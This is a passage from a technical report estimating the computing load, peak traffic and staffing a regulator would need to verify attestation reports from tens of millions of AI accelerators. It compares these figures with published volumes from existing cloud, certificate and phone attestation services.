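Large peaks come from events that affect many chips at once, such as a verifier outage. If the verifier is down for an hour, every chip in the base case misses one report. If all 30 million then report within ten minutes after it returns, 50,000 reports arrive each second, a peak factor of six. The verifier then needs 500 cores instead of 84, and incoming traffic rises to 4 gigabits a second. This assumes each late report replaces the chip's next scheduled one. Otherwise the rate is about 58,000 a second.

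A longer outage does not produce a larger peak. Each report must contain a fresh nonce, and chips cannot get nonces while the verifier is down, so no backlog of reports builds up. Even after a week's outage, each chip would have only one report to send.

The time the verifier needs to catch up depends on its spare capacity:

t = Q / (M − R)

Q is the number of overdue reports, M is the highest rate the verifier can handle, and R is the average rate at which scheduled reports keep arriving. A verifier that can handle twice the average load would clear 30 million overdue reports in an hour, and one that can handle seven times the average would take ten minutes. A verifier that can handle only the average load would never catch up.

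Retries can make the overload worse. Suppose the verifier can handle 16,700 reports a second, and every chip that gets no answer within a minute tries again. Thirty million chips then send 500,000 reports a second, 30 times what the verifier can process. If it handles them in order of arrival, most of the reports it reaches come from chips that have already timed out and requested a new nonce, so most of its work is wasted.

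Amazon described an overload of this kind in its public account of a September 2015 failure of DynamoDB, its database service. After a brief network fault, many storage servers requested their work assignments from an internal service at the same time. The service responded too slowly, so the servers retried, and the retries slowed it down even for servers that the fault had not affected. Amazon's engineers could not add capacity until they paused the requests.

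Chips can avoid this by waiting longer after each failure and choosing the exact retry time at random. The maximum wait could start at one minute and double after each failure until it reaches 32 minutes. A chip would then make about eight attempts in the first hour instead of 60. The random timing keeps chips that failed together from all retrying at once. Spread over 32 minutes, 30 million retries arrive at 15,600 a second, which a verifier with twice the average capacity can handle.

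The regulator can also limit the rate of reports directly, because no chip can sign a valid report without a nonce. An overloaded verifier could issue nonces only for the reports it can handle and send the other chips a short message telling them when to try again.

A staggered schedule removes the peak. The regulator assigns each chip a second of the hour in which to report, for instance by computing it from the chip's identification number, and a chip that misses its turn waits for its turn in the next hour.

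| How 30 million chips report after an outage | Reports per second | Peak factor | Cores | Traffic (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All within one minute | 500,000 | 60 | 5,000 | 40 |
| Within ten minutes | 50,000 | 6 | 500 | 4 |
| Within 32 minutes | 15,600 | 1.9 | 156 | 1.25 |
| Each at its usual time in the next hour | 8,300 | 1 | 84 | 0.67 |

Waiting for the usual time extends the gap in the record by up to an hour. An owner who wanted to run unapproved firmware during that gap would have a reason to cause the outage. A regulator worried about this could pay for the ten-minute case, since renting 500 cores for an hour costs about $50 at the price assumed earlier. The database would probably be overloaded before the processors, because one server that can record 8,300 reports a second would be far too slow for 50,000 a second.

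A firmware fix that every chip has to install and confirm with a new report also creates a load peak. The extra reports would add 4 per cent to the base case if owners installed the fix over one day, and would double the load if they installed it within an hour. Each chip would also send a new certificate, so a verifier that normally checks one signature per report would have to check about three. Owners would probably need days or weeks, since they have to take chips out of service to update them.

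Training jobs could also cause peaks if the rules were badly written. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 language models, notes that one failed GPU may force a whole job to restart. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a study mostly by Meta engineers, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) expect a job using 100,000 GPUs to have a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If each failure restarted the job and every chip then had to report, the chips would send 8 million extra reports a day, compared with 2.4 million hourly ones. A rule that requires reports at restart should therefore apply when the chip resets, not when the training program restarts.

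### Junk reports

Anyone who can reach the verifier can send it false reports. Making one takes almost no computing, since the sender can copy a genuine certificate chain and fill the signature field with random numbers, but the verifier must run a full signature check to reject it. A sender with a 10-gigabit connection could deliver 125,000 reports of 10,000 bytes every second. Checking one signature on each would occupy 125 cores, more than the genuine reports in the base case need. If the verifier also rechecked the copied certificates each time, it would need 1,250 cores.

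The verifier can reject nearly all of this traffic before it checks any signature. It can test whether the message has the right length and format, whether the chip is on the register, and whether it recently issued the nonce to that chip and has not yet received it in a report. If these tests take ten microseconds per report, 125,000 junk reports a second occupy about 1.25 cores.

An attacker could get around the nonce test by requesting real nonces, so the regulator should issue them only to registered operators. Each operator's server could also share a secret key with the regulator and attach to each report a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the key can compute. Checking the tag means hashing the report, which by eBATS's figures takes about a fortieth of the processor time of a P-384 check. *Measured boot and host attestation* describes a related precaution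 in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where each cluster of servers has its own attestation service in a locked-down environment and a certificate system checks where each request came from.

These tests do not help if junk traffic fills the regulator's network connection. Private connections to the five largest owners would protect most of the fleet. Smaller operators would still depend on a network provider to filter the traffic before it reached the regulator.

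A report with an invalid signature proves nothing about the chip it names, because anyone could have sent it. If officials opened a case for each one, a company could trigger thousands of cases about a competitor's chips. The verifier should discard these reports and act only if the chip fails to send a valid one by its deadline.

### Reports that fail without wrongdoing

In the base case, the regulator receives 720 million reports a day. If 1 in 10,000 fails for an innocent reason, that makes 72,000 alarms a day. At ten minutes each, they take 12,000 staff-hours, or 1,500 people working eight-hour shifts. If each person works 220 days a year, the regulator would have to employ about 2,500 people to cover every day. At an assumed $100,000 per employee, they would cost $250 million a year, over 3,000 times as much as the 84 cores that check the signatures.

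If the failure rate per report stayed the same, daily reporting would cut the alarms to 3,000 a day, which 63 people could handle. Reporting every minute would raise them to 4.3 million a day and require 90,000 people.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is a guess. The nearest evidence comes from Keylime, an open-source system that attests servers using the TPM, a security chip, and can also monitor the files they run. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates made honest machines fail Keylime's attestation. Automatically generating the list of approved files as the software changed reduced the problem. The summary does not give a failure rate, and one measured on Keylime would be hard to apply to GPUs, because an operating system contains thousands of files that change often, whereas a GPU's report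 covers firmware that its owner may update once a month.

The same cause could still affect accelerators. An owner might install a new driver before the regulator had added its reference values, and every updated chip would then fail until they were added. If 1 per cent of monthly updates were installed a day too early, about 10,000 chips would send 240,000 failed reports each day, or 1 in 3,000 reports. The regulator could prevent most of these failures by requiring manufacturers to submit reference values before they release new firmware.

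Other failures would come from the software and services between the chip and the regulator. Intel's Trust Authority returns an error instead of a result if Nvidia's attestation service is unavailable. Intel's C client also returns an error if even one GPU in the machine is of an unsupported type.

The number of cases behind the 72,000 alarms depends on how long the faults last. If every fault were a brief network error, one retry would clear almost all of them. The chance of two independent failures in a row is 1 in 100 million, so about seven reports a day would fail again. If every fault lasted all day, the 72,000 failures would come from 3,000 chips, each failing 24 times. In either case, officials would waste most of their time if they examined every failed report separately.

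With automatic retries, an owner whose chip reported unapproved firmware could load the approved version and pass the second time. Retries should therefore clear only timeouts and damaged messages. A report with a valid signature but the wrong measurements is evidence of what the chip was running, and the regulator should keep it even if the next report passes.

### Chips that go silent

Broken chips send no reports. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the most detailed public count of failures in a large training run. Over 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 47 planned and 419 unexpected. At the same rate, a fleet of 30 million would have between 14,200 and 14,500 unexpected interruptions a day, depending on whether the paper's "16K" means 16,384 or 16,000. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, or 35 per cent. The paper gives 30.1 per cent,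 which is wrong because the causes it lists add up to 419.

Newer data give both higher and lower rates. Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, that would scale to about 8,600 a day for the whole fleet. Their figure of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs scales to 24,000 a day. The larger job may fail more often per GPU because it spans several buildings and depends on more network equipment. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running through failures, cites a much higher rate from Meta, a mean of 7.9 hours between failures in a 1,024-GPU job.

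| Source | GPUs in the job | Interruptions a day, scaled to 30 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, measured | about 32,000 | 8,600 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | about 16,000 | 14,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, larger job | 100,000 | 24,000 |
| Meta's figure in *TrainMover* | 1,024 | 89,000 |

All four figures come from Meta's training jobs, so they may not represent chips that mostly answer users' queries or sit idle. Some interruptions also leave a chip able to report. Software bugs caused 54 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run, and a chip can still report after its training program crashes. If only the 268 interruptions that Meta attributed to GPUs stopped a chip from reporting, about 9,000 chips in the fleet would stop reporting each day.

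One repair can stop a whole server from reporting. If technicians took eight GPUs offline for each of 14,000 failures a day and each repair lasted three days, about 340,000 chips, roughly 1 per cent of the fleet, would be offline at any moment. They would miss 8 million reports a day, over 100 times the number of alarms from failed reports. The regulator would have to treat each repair as one case rather than count every missed report.

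For a regulator trying to prevent smuggling, chips that stop reporting matter more than failed reports, since a stolen chip and a broken one both go silent. An operator with 100,000 chips would expect about 17,000 interruptions a year at the Llama 3 rate, and published rates differ by a factor of ten, so a few hundred missing chips would not stand out. The regulator would need records of individual chips, such as proof that the manufacturer had received a faulty one for replacement.

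### What Microsoft does when a host fails

Microsoft requires each Azure host (a physical server) to pass attestation before it handles customer data. If a host fails, Microsoft blocks all communication to and from it and opens an incident. Staff then look for the root cause and any sign of compromise. Microsoft repairs the host and lets it request to rejoin the fleet only after staff finish this analysis. Microsoft's description of the process does not include the number of hosts that fail or the time an investigation takes.

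Other cloud systems also isolate failed machines. According to Peters and Almasi (2021), IBM's cloud uses Keylime to check hardware before any customer workload runs on it and keeps checking it afterwards. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected a violation in under a second, and other servers cut off the machine in about three seconds. Finding the cause takes much longer. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven faulty hosts, and each investigation took several hours to several days.

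A regulator could not follow Microsoft's procedure for every failed report. If each of the 72,000 daily alarms took one investigator a day to analyze, the regulator would need 72,000 investigators on duty. Microsoft also owns its hosts, employs the people who repair them and can switch customers to other machines. A regulator would have to ask the owner, often in another country, for access.

Automatically blocking chips whose reports fail would do even more harm. A training run on 100,000 chips sends 2.4 million hourly reports a day, so at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 the regulator would wrongly block a chip every six minutes. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a synchronised job of that size takes up to ten minutes, so the run would never make progress. Their method, which restarts only the affected part of the job, cuts the pause to three minutes, but the run would still lose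 about half its time to false alarms. A regulator should block a chip only after somebody has confirmed a violation or the owner has missed a deadline to explain the failed report.

### How many people the regulator would need

Automatic retries, grouping alarms by cause and asking the operator to investigate first would each reduce the number of staff the regulator needs. The table shows the effect of applying them in turn to the 72,000 daily alarms, if retries clear 90 per cent of alarms, each cause accounts for ten of the remaining alarms on average, and operators settle 90 per cent of the resulting cases. The time per case rises because the easy cases drop out first.

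| Stage | Cases a day | Time per case | Staff-hours a day | People on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff examine every alarm | 72,000 | 10 minutes | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| After automatic retries | 7,200 | 10 minutes | 1,200 | 150 |
| After grouping by cause | 720 | 1 hour | 720 | 90 |
| After operators investigate | 72 | 4 hours | 288 | 36 |

Grouping alarms by cause cuts the number of cases more than it cuts the work, because finding a shared cause takes longer than closing one alarm. Among the numerical errors at Meta, about five interruptions shared each cause. If every cause had taken five hours to find, the regulator would have spent an hour per alarm instead of ten minutes. Grouping works best when one fault affects thousands of chips, as when a regulator is late in approving new firmware. But it could hide a real violation if an owner loaded unapproved firmware while many other chips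 were failing because of a legitimate update. Officials should check that every chip in a group reported the same measurements.

The case for letting operators investigate first is stronger, because they already do most of this work. The Llama 3 run needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days, and automation handled the other interruptions. At that rate, a fleet of 30 million accelerators would need such intervention about 100 times a day, spread across all operators. Salpekar and colleagues tested a diagnostic tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the faulty server in 97.8 per cent of cases. An operator can also check the machine's logs and send a technician, while the regulator has only the report.

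Operators could also use this arrangement to explain away violations, so the regulator would have to check a sample of the cases they close. Re-examining 5 per cent of the 648 cases that operators settle each day, at an hour each, would take four people. Checking the repair records of 1 per cent of 14,000 silent chips, at half an hour each, would take another nine. With the 36 investigators, that makes about 50 people on duty, or 80 employees after allowing for weekends and holidays. They would cost about $8 million a year.

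This estimate depends on its assumed rates. If retries cleared half the alarms instead of 90 per cent, the regulator would need 180 investigators on duty instead of 36. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would reduce the 36 to about four. Before setting a reporting interval, a regulator could measure these rates in a trial with a few operators. A month-long trial with 100,000 chips reporting hourly would produce 72 million reports and, at the assumed rate, about 7,200 failures.

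The checks on silent chips would catch large thefts more reliably than small ones. If an owner declared 500 stolen chips broken and the regulator demanded proof for a random 1 per cent of such declarations, the chance of it asking about at least one stolen chip would be over 99 per cent. The chance would be 63 per cent for 100 stolen chips and about 10 per cent for ten.

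## Comparison with published volumes from large attestation and signature services

In the base case, the regulator would receive 720 million reports a day, or about 8,300 a second. The estimates so far combine arithmetic with benchmarks of single operations, so they don't show whether a service of that size works in practice. Several companies run services with larger published volumes, but most of those volumes are for operations other than checking a chip's report, and some of those operations take much less computing.

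### Checks of cloud hosts

The closest existing equivalent is a cloud company checking its own servers. According to Microsoft's *Platform integrity and security overview*, Azure has millions of hosts, adds thousands more and takes thousands through maintenance each day, and verifies each host before it joins the fleet. If "thousands" means 5,000 in both cases, Azure makes about 10,000 checks a day, or one every nine seconds. Thirty million chips reporting once a day would send 3,000 times as many reports, and 72,000 times as many in the base case.

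The gap is smaller if Microsoft also checks hosts while they run. Microsoft writes that a host tampered with in the data centre will fail at its "next attestation", which implies that checks recur, but it gives no schedule. If Azure had 5 million hosts and each attested every hour, they would send about 1,400 reports a second, a sixth of the base case. Each Azure cluster has its own attestation service, so no single verifier would receive them all. A regulator could similarly divide its work by region or owner.

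Microsoft also runs Azure Attestation, a separate service for customers who want to check the machines they rent. Microsoft says the service checks every confidential virtual machine automatically at boot. Virtual machines with a feature called Trusted Launch can also submit measurements periodically while they run. The service returns a signed token that is valid for eight hours, and Microsoft says customers cannot change this period. If 30 million accelerators each renewed such a token when it expired, the verifier would receive about 1,040 requests a second, an eighth of the base case.

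Microsoft's documentation does not include the number of requests Azure Attestation receives. *Microsoft Azure Attestation is now generally available* (Dittakavi, 2021) lists Azure SQL Database as a user of the service but gives no volume. Google, Amazon, Meta and IBM also run large fleets, and may check running machines more or less often than Microsoft does.

### Measured verifier throughput

In 2016 the developers of Keylime measured how many attestation reports its verifier could check on a server with a six-core Intel processor. A physical TPM took about 0.7 seconds to sign a quote, the TPM's version of an attestation report, so the developers excluded this delay by using 500 test machines that immediately returned a quote prepared in advance. The server fetched and checked somewhat more than 2,000 quotes a second, and its speed rose in proportion to the number of processes until the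 processor was fully used.

About four of those servers could keep up with the arrival rate in the base case. However, a Keylime quote takes less work to check than a GPU's report, because its RSA signature is quick to check and Keylime looks up the machine's key in a register instead of following a certificate chain. Each check also used about 400 bytes of traffic, compared with the 10,000 assumed for an accelerator.

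Keylime's developers also measured how distance affects throughput. With 50 processes checking 250 machines, the verifier handled 937 quotes a second at a round-trip time of 4 milliseconds, 208 at 100 milliseconds and 141 at 150 milliseconds. Each process waited for one machine's answer before moving to the next, and each check took about 2.4 round trips. A regulator that fetched reports this way from data centres with a 150-millisecond round-trip time would need about 3,000 processes in the base case, most of them idle. It could avoid this by letting chips send their reports and by handling many connections in each process.

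More recent tests give similar speeds. *CCxTrust* (2024) describes a system that combines TPM quotes with reports from AMD's protected virtual machines. In a simulation with more than 10,000 machines, its server took less than 0.3 milliseconds on average to verify a report. The paper also gives about 1 millisecond for an AMD report and 300 milliseconds for a TPM quote, but states that the AMD report took longer. The 300 milliseconds is probably a misprint for 300 microseconds, which would agree with the average.

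*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) tests a server that produces a new attestation report for each connection. Throughput levelled off at 270 to 290 requests a second because generating one report takes 3.4 milliseconds and the server generates them one at a time. This limit would not affect a regulator, because each accelerator signs its own report, at most once a minute. The client, which checks the report, used 1.09 to 1.24 milliseconds of processor time per request on Linux and up to 4.4 milliseconds on Windows. At those speeds, the base case would take nine or ten cores on Linux and up to 37 on Windows.

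Special hardware can also sign quickly. *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023) reports that one cryptographic card signed 7,500 quotes a second before its response time grew too long. The paper concludes that a card could serve 7,500 virtual machines that each need a quote every second, or 27,000 that each need one every hour. The second number appears to be a thousand times too low, since 7,500 signatures a second is 27 million an hour. A regulator would need two such cards to sign the result of every check in the base case, compared with the five modules estimated earlier.

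| Test | Operation | Measured speed | Needed for the base case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keylime, 2016 | Fetch and check a TPM quote | Over 2,000 a second on six cores | About 4 servers |
| *CCxTrust* | Check an AMD report | About 1 millisecond | 8 or 9 cores |
| *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* | Client's work per connection, on Linux | 1.09 to 1.24 milliseconds | 9 or 10 cores |
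| *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* | Sign a quote | 7,500 a second on one card | 2 cards |

The two results in milliseconds are close to the earlier estimate of about ten cores for a verifier that caches certificates and uses a fast signature library. None of the tests used Nvidia's reports or queried a revocation service for every certificate, so they do not cover the less efficient 84-core case.

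### Why a rate limit is not a capacity

Attestation services often limit how many requests a customer may send. Intel's Trust Authority allows 1,000 requests per five minutes, or 3.3 a second, and two a second in its pilot environments (Intel, 2025). Intel doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each customer or to each access key, but it would be implausibly low if all customers shared it. The base-case load is 2,500 times the limit of 3.3 requests a second.

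This comparison gives little information about how much load Intel's service could handle. One request can cover eight GPUs, so a customer at the limit could check 96,000 GPUs an hour. About 310 such customers would match the base case, but Intel has not published how many it could serve at once.

Nvidia's limits are less specific. It announced that its attestation, reference-value and revocation services would require an access key from 15 August 2025 and that it would slow down requests without one, but it gave no number. It offered free access for research and a commercial licence. Microsoft's FAQ for Azure Attestation lists no limit. Microsoft's troubleshooting guide for the service covers errors caused by missing permissions and invalid evidence but not by too many requests.

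Google's Play Integrity service lets an app check whether it is running on a genuine Android device with unmodified software. By default, each app may make 10,000 requests a day, according to Google's *Setup*. Apps make over 20 billion checks a day in total, according to Google, which is more than two million times the default limit for one app. Developers can apply for a higher limit, and the highest band on Google's application form is 100 million or more queries a day. An app in that band would send at least as many queries as 100 million chips that each report once a day.

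According to a developer's post, *Questions About App Attestation Rate Limiting and AppID-Level Quotas*, Apple recommends that an app add no more than 10 million users a day to App Attest, its attestation service for iPhones. The post does not include a total for all apps.

A limit on requests protects an operator from one customer's mistakes, such as software that retries too often. It also means that a regulator could not rely on a manufacturer's public service without special arrangements. In the base case, checking every certificate afresh would send Nvidia's revocation service 33,000 queries a second, and reusing each chip's two answers for a day would still send about 700. At either rate, the regulator would need an agreement with Nvidia about capacity.

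### Services with billions of operations

The next table lists the published volumes. Azure's figure is based on an assumed 10,000 checks a day, and the figure for Windows licensing is based on reading "billions" as 2 billion, the smallest number the word allows.

| Service | Operation | Published volume | Per second | Date | Multiple of the base case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure hosts | Check before joining the fleet | Thousands added and thousands maintained daily | 0.1 | 2024 | 1/72,000 |
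| Windows licensing | Licence requests and related cryptographic operations | Billions a day | At least 23,000 | July 2025 | At least 2.8 |
| Let's Encrypt OCSP, own servers | Answer a revocation query | 15,000 a second | 15,000 | Peak, 2025 | 1.8 |
| Let's Encrypt OCSP, delivery network | Answer a revocation query, mostly from stored copies | 340 billion a month | 140,000 | Peak, 2025 | 17 |
| Google Play Integrity | Check an app and its device | Over 20 billion a day | 231,000 | 2025 | 28 |

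#### Windows licensing

Shekhar (2025), in *Announcing*, describes how Microsoft moved the service that licenses Windows, desktop applications and games to Azure. The service processes "billions of licensing requests and related cryptographic operations each day". This figure counts requests and operations together, and one request may need several operations. The base case can be counted as 720 million reports a day, as 7.2 billion signature checks without certificate caching, or as 780 million checks with it. The licensing service is therefore larger than the base case measured in reports or in checks with caching, and possibly smaller than the base case measured in checks without caching.

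Shekhar calls the licensing service the highest-throughput cryptographic workload ever run on Azure, and Microsoft built special features into its hardware security modules to support it. A regulator would not need the same equipment, because verifying reports takes only public keys and can run on any processor. The licensing service depends on secret keys that must stay inside protected hardware, so each operation that uses a module is harder to scale than a signature check. The service is therefore strong evidence that an operator can process hundreds of millions of reports a day.

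Shekhar does not say how often each computer contacts the service. The announcement also leaves out how much the service stores about each request, so it is of little help in estimating the size of the regulator's database.

#### Revocation queries

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to websites, ran an OCSP service for browsers until August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that the service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. It gives the rate as more than 140,000 requests a second at Akamai's content delivery network, which kept copies of answers, and 15,000 a second at Let's Encrypt's own servers.

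Other published figures differ. Dividing 340 billion by the seconds in a 30-day month gives 131,000 a second. Helme, who writes about web security, got weekly totals from Aas that work out to 137,000 a second for the delivery network and 18,000 for Let's Encrypt's own servers. ISRG (2025), the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, reports about 50,000 a second at the start of 2025. The two higher estimates are close, but both rely on Aas. Even the lowest total is six times the base-case rate.

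Most of that traffic required no new signature, because one signed answer about a popular website's certificate can serve everyone who visits the site. In 2022 the delivery network handled 98 to 99 per cent of requests by sending out copies of signed answers (Christofferson, 2022, *Let's Encrypt improves how we manage OCSP responses*). Attestation reports cannot be cached this way, because each one contains a new nonce and concerns a single chip.

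The figure for Let's Encrypt's own servers is the fairer comparison, and a test that Christofferson describes supports it. In 2022 engineers deliberately deleted cached answers from the delivery network so that requests went directly to Let's Encrypt. Deleting a sixteenth of the answers brought in about 12,500 requests a second, 1.5 times the base-case rate. The service kept responding as they deleted an eighth, a quarter, half and finally all of the answers. Before the redesign that made this possible, Let's Encrypt could have answered at most 6 per cent of its OCSP traffic itself.

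The redesign mainly reduced the load on the database. Let's Encrypt had previously signed OCSP responses in advance and written them to a relational database at regular intervals. After the redesign, it signed each response only on request, kept a copy in memory, and stored only the certificate's status in the database. Its hardware security modules could sign fast enough to replace any lost copies. A regulator could not fully copy this design, because it must record something about every report, while an OCSP service mostly reads. The comparison is therefore good evidence for the regulator's web servers but weaker evidence for its database.

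Let's Encrypt closed the service mainly to protect privacy, since each query showed Let's Encrypt which website somebody was visiting. Aas adds that running OCSP took considerable resources every year. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocation lists instead. If Nvidia did the same for its GPUs, it would no longer learn from revocation queries which chips the regulator was checking.

#### Phone attestation

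Google's 20 billion daily checks are the largest published volume in this comparison and come from the service most like the regulator's. Google controls the checking service and much of the software on the phones, but it doesn't control the owners, some of whom want to run modified software undetected. By contrast, Microsoft controls both the Azure hosts and the service that checks them.

Each device also makes repeated checks, as each accelerator would send repeated reports. Google's fraud protection covers more than 2.8 billion Android devices. If these devices made all the Play Integrity checks, each would make an average of about seven a day, a rate between daily and hourly reporting. Some devices make many more. Google groups devices by how many requests they have recently made through one app, and its lowest level includes up to ten standard requests in an hour.

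It is less clear how much work each check involves. According to Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, Play Integrity uses Android's key attestation, in which the phone's hardware certifies a key. Checking that attestation involves checking certificates and signatures, as with an accelerator. But Google offers two kinds of request, "classic" and "standard". Each app has one daily quota for requesting results and another for having Google decrypt them. Both kinds of request count towards the decryption quota. Every classic request also counts towards the request quota, but for standard requests only the preparation does, which suggests that Google does part of the work for standard requests once and reuses it. Google advises developers to keep classic requests for infrequent, high-value actions.

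9to5Google (2024) also reported a change that cut the device signals Google has to collect and evaluate on its servers by about 90 per cent and made verdicts up to 80 per cent faster. Google planned to move every developer to the new method in May 2025. Many of the 20 billion checks therefore probably need less computation than a complete check of an attestation report, though they may need no less than a check for which the verifier has cached every certificate.

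Apple's service saves work in the same way. According to a reply in *App Attest Suddenly Failing in Production*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, an app should request an attestation only once per installation. After that it uses "assertions", which the phone produces without contacting Apple. An accelerator that sent its certificates once and afterwards signed only its reports would work similarly. Apple's load grows with new installations, so it would be a better guide to the work of registering 30 million chips than of checking their hourly reports. At 10 million a day, registration would take three days.

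Google's figure can't be used to estimate how many staff a regulator would need. Developers requesting a higher quota must state on the form what they will do with the results, and the options include denying access, limiting some features, and taking no action while they collect data. An app can refuse a suspicious phone automatically, and a mistake inconveniences one user. But a regulator that receives a bad report from a chip in a training cluster has to find out what happened, as Microsoft does when an Azure host fails.

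#### Certificate logs

Public logs of web certificates resemble the hash log that a regulator might keep. But a certificate goes into a log when an authority issues it, so the number of entries doesn't depend on how often the certificate is used. A chip that reported hourly, by contrast, would add 8,760 entries a year. Certificate logs are therefore a precedent for the data structure, and for the case where the regulator stores a report only when a chip's configuration changes.

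### Precedents for daily, hourly and every-minute reporting

Even 100 million chips reporting daily would send only about 1,200 reports a second, roughly half the rate that one six-core server checked in Keylime's test. A GPU report with ten P-384 checks would need more computing than a Keylime quote, but a second or third server would cover the difference. Azure's host attestation shows that an operator can run such checks routinely on millions of machines, although the published numbers do not establish that Azure checks each machine every day.

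Hourly reporting would produce 1,400 to 28,000 reports a second, which is within the range that Windows licensing and Let's Encrypt's own servers have handled. The base case is below both. The largest hourly case, 100 million chips, would produce 2.4 billion reports a day. That is about the lowest number that "billions" could mean for Windows licensing, and nearly twice the peak of 15,000 requests a second that reached Let's Encrypt's own servers. Google's volume is eight times that of the largest case, so it would be a precedent even if only one in eight of its checks were as demanding as a chip's report.

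The precedents for reporting every minute are weaker. Five million chips would send 83,000 reports a second, about a third of Google's volume and less than Let's Encrypt's delivery network handled. But the delivery network mostly returned stored answers, and Google probably reuses earlier work. A regulator could cache certificates, but would still have to check a new signature and record a result for every report. Thirty million chips would send 500,000 reports a second, more than twice Google's volume. One hundred million would send 1.7 million, seven times Google's and at least 70 times the lower estimate for Windows licensing.
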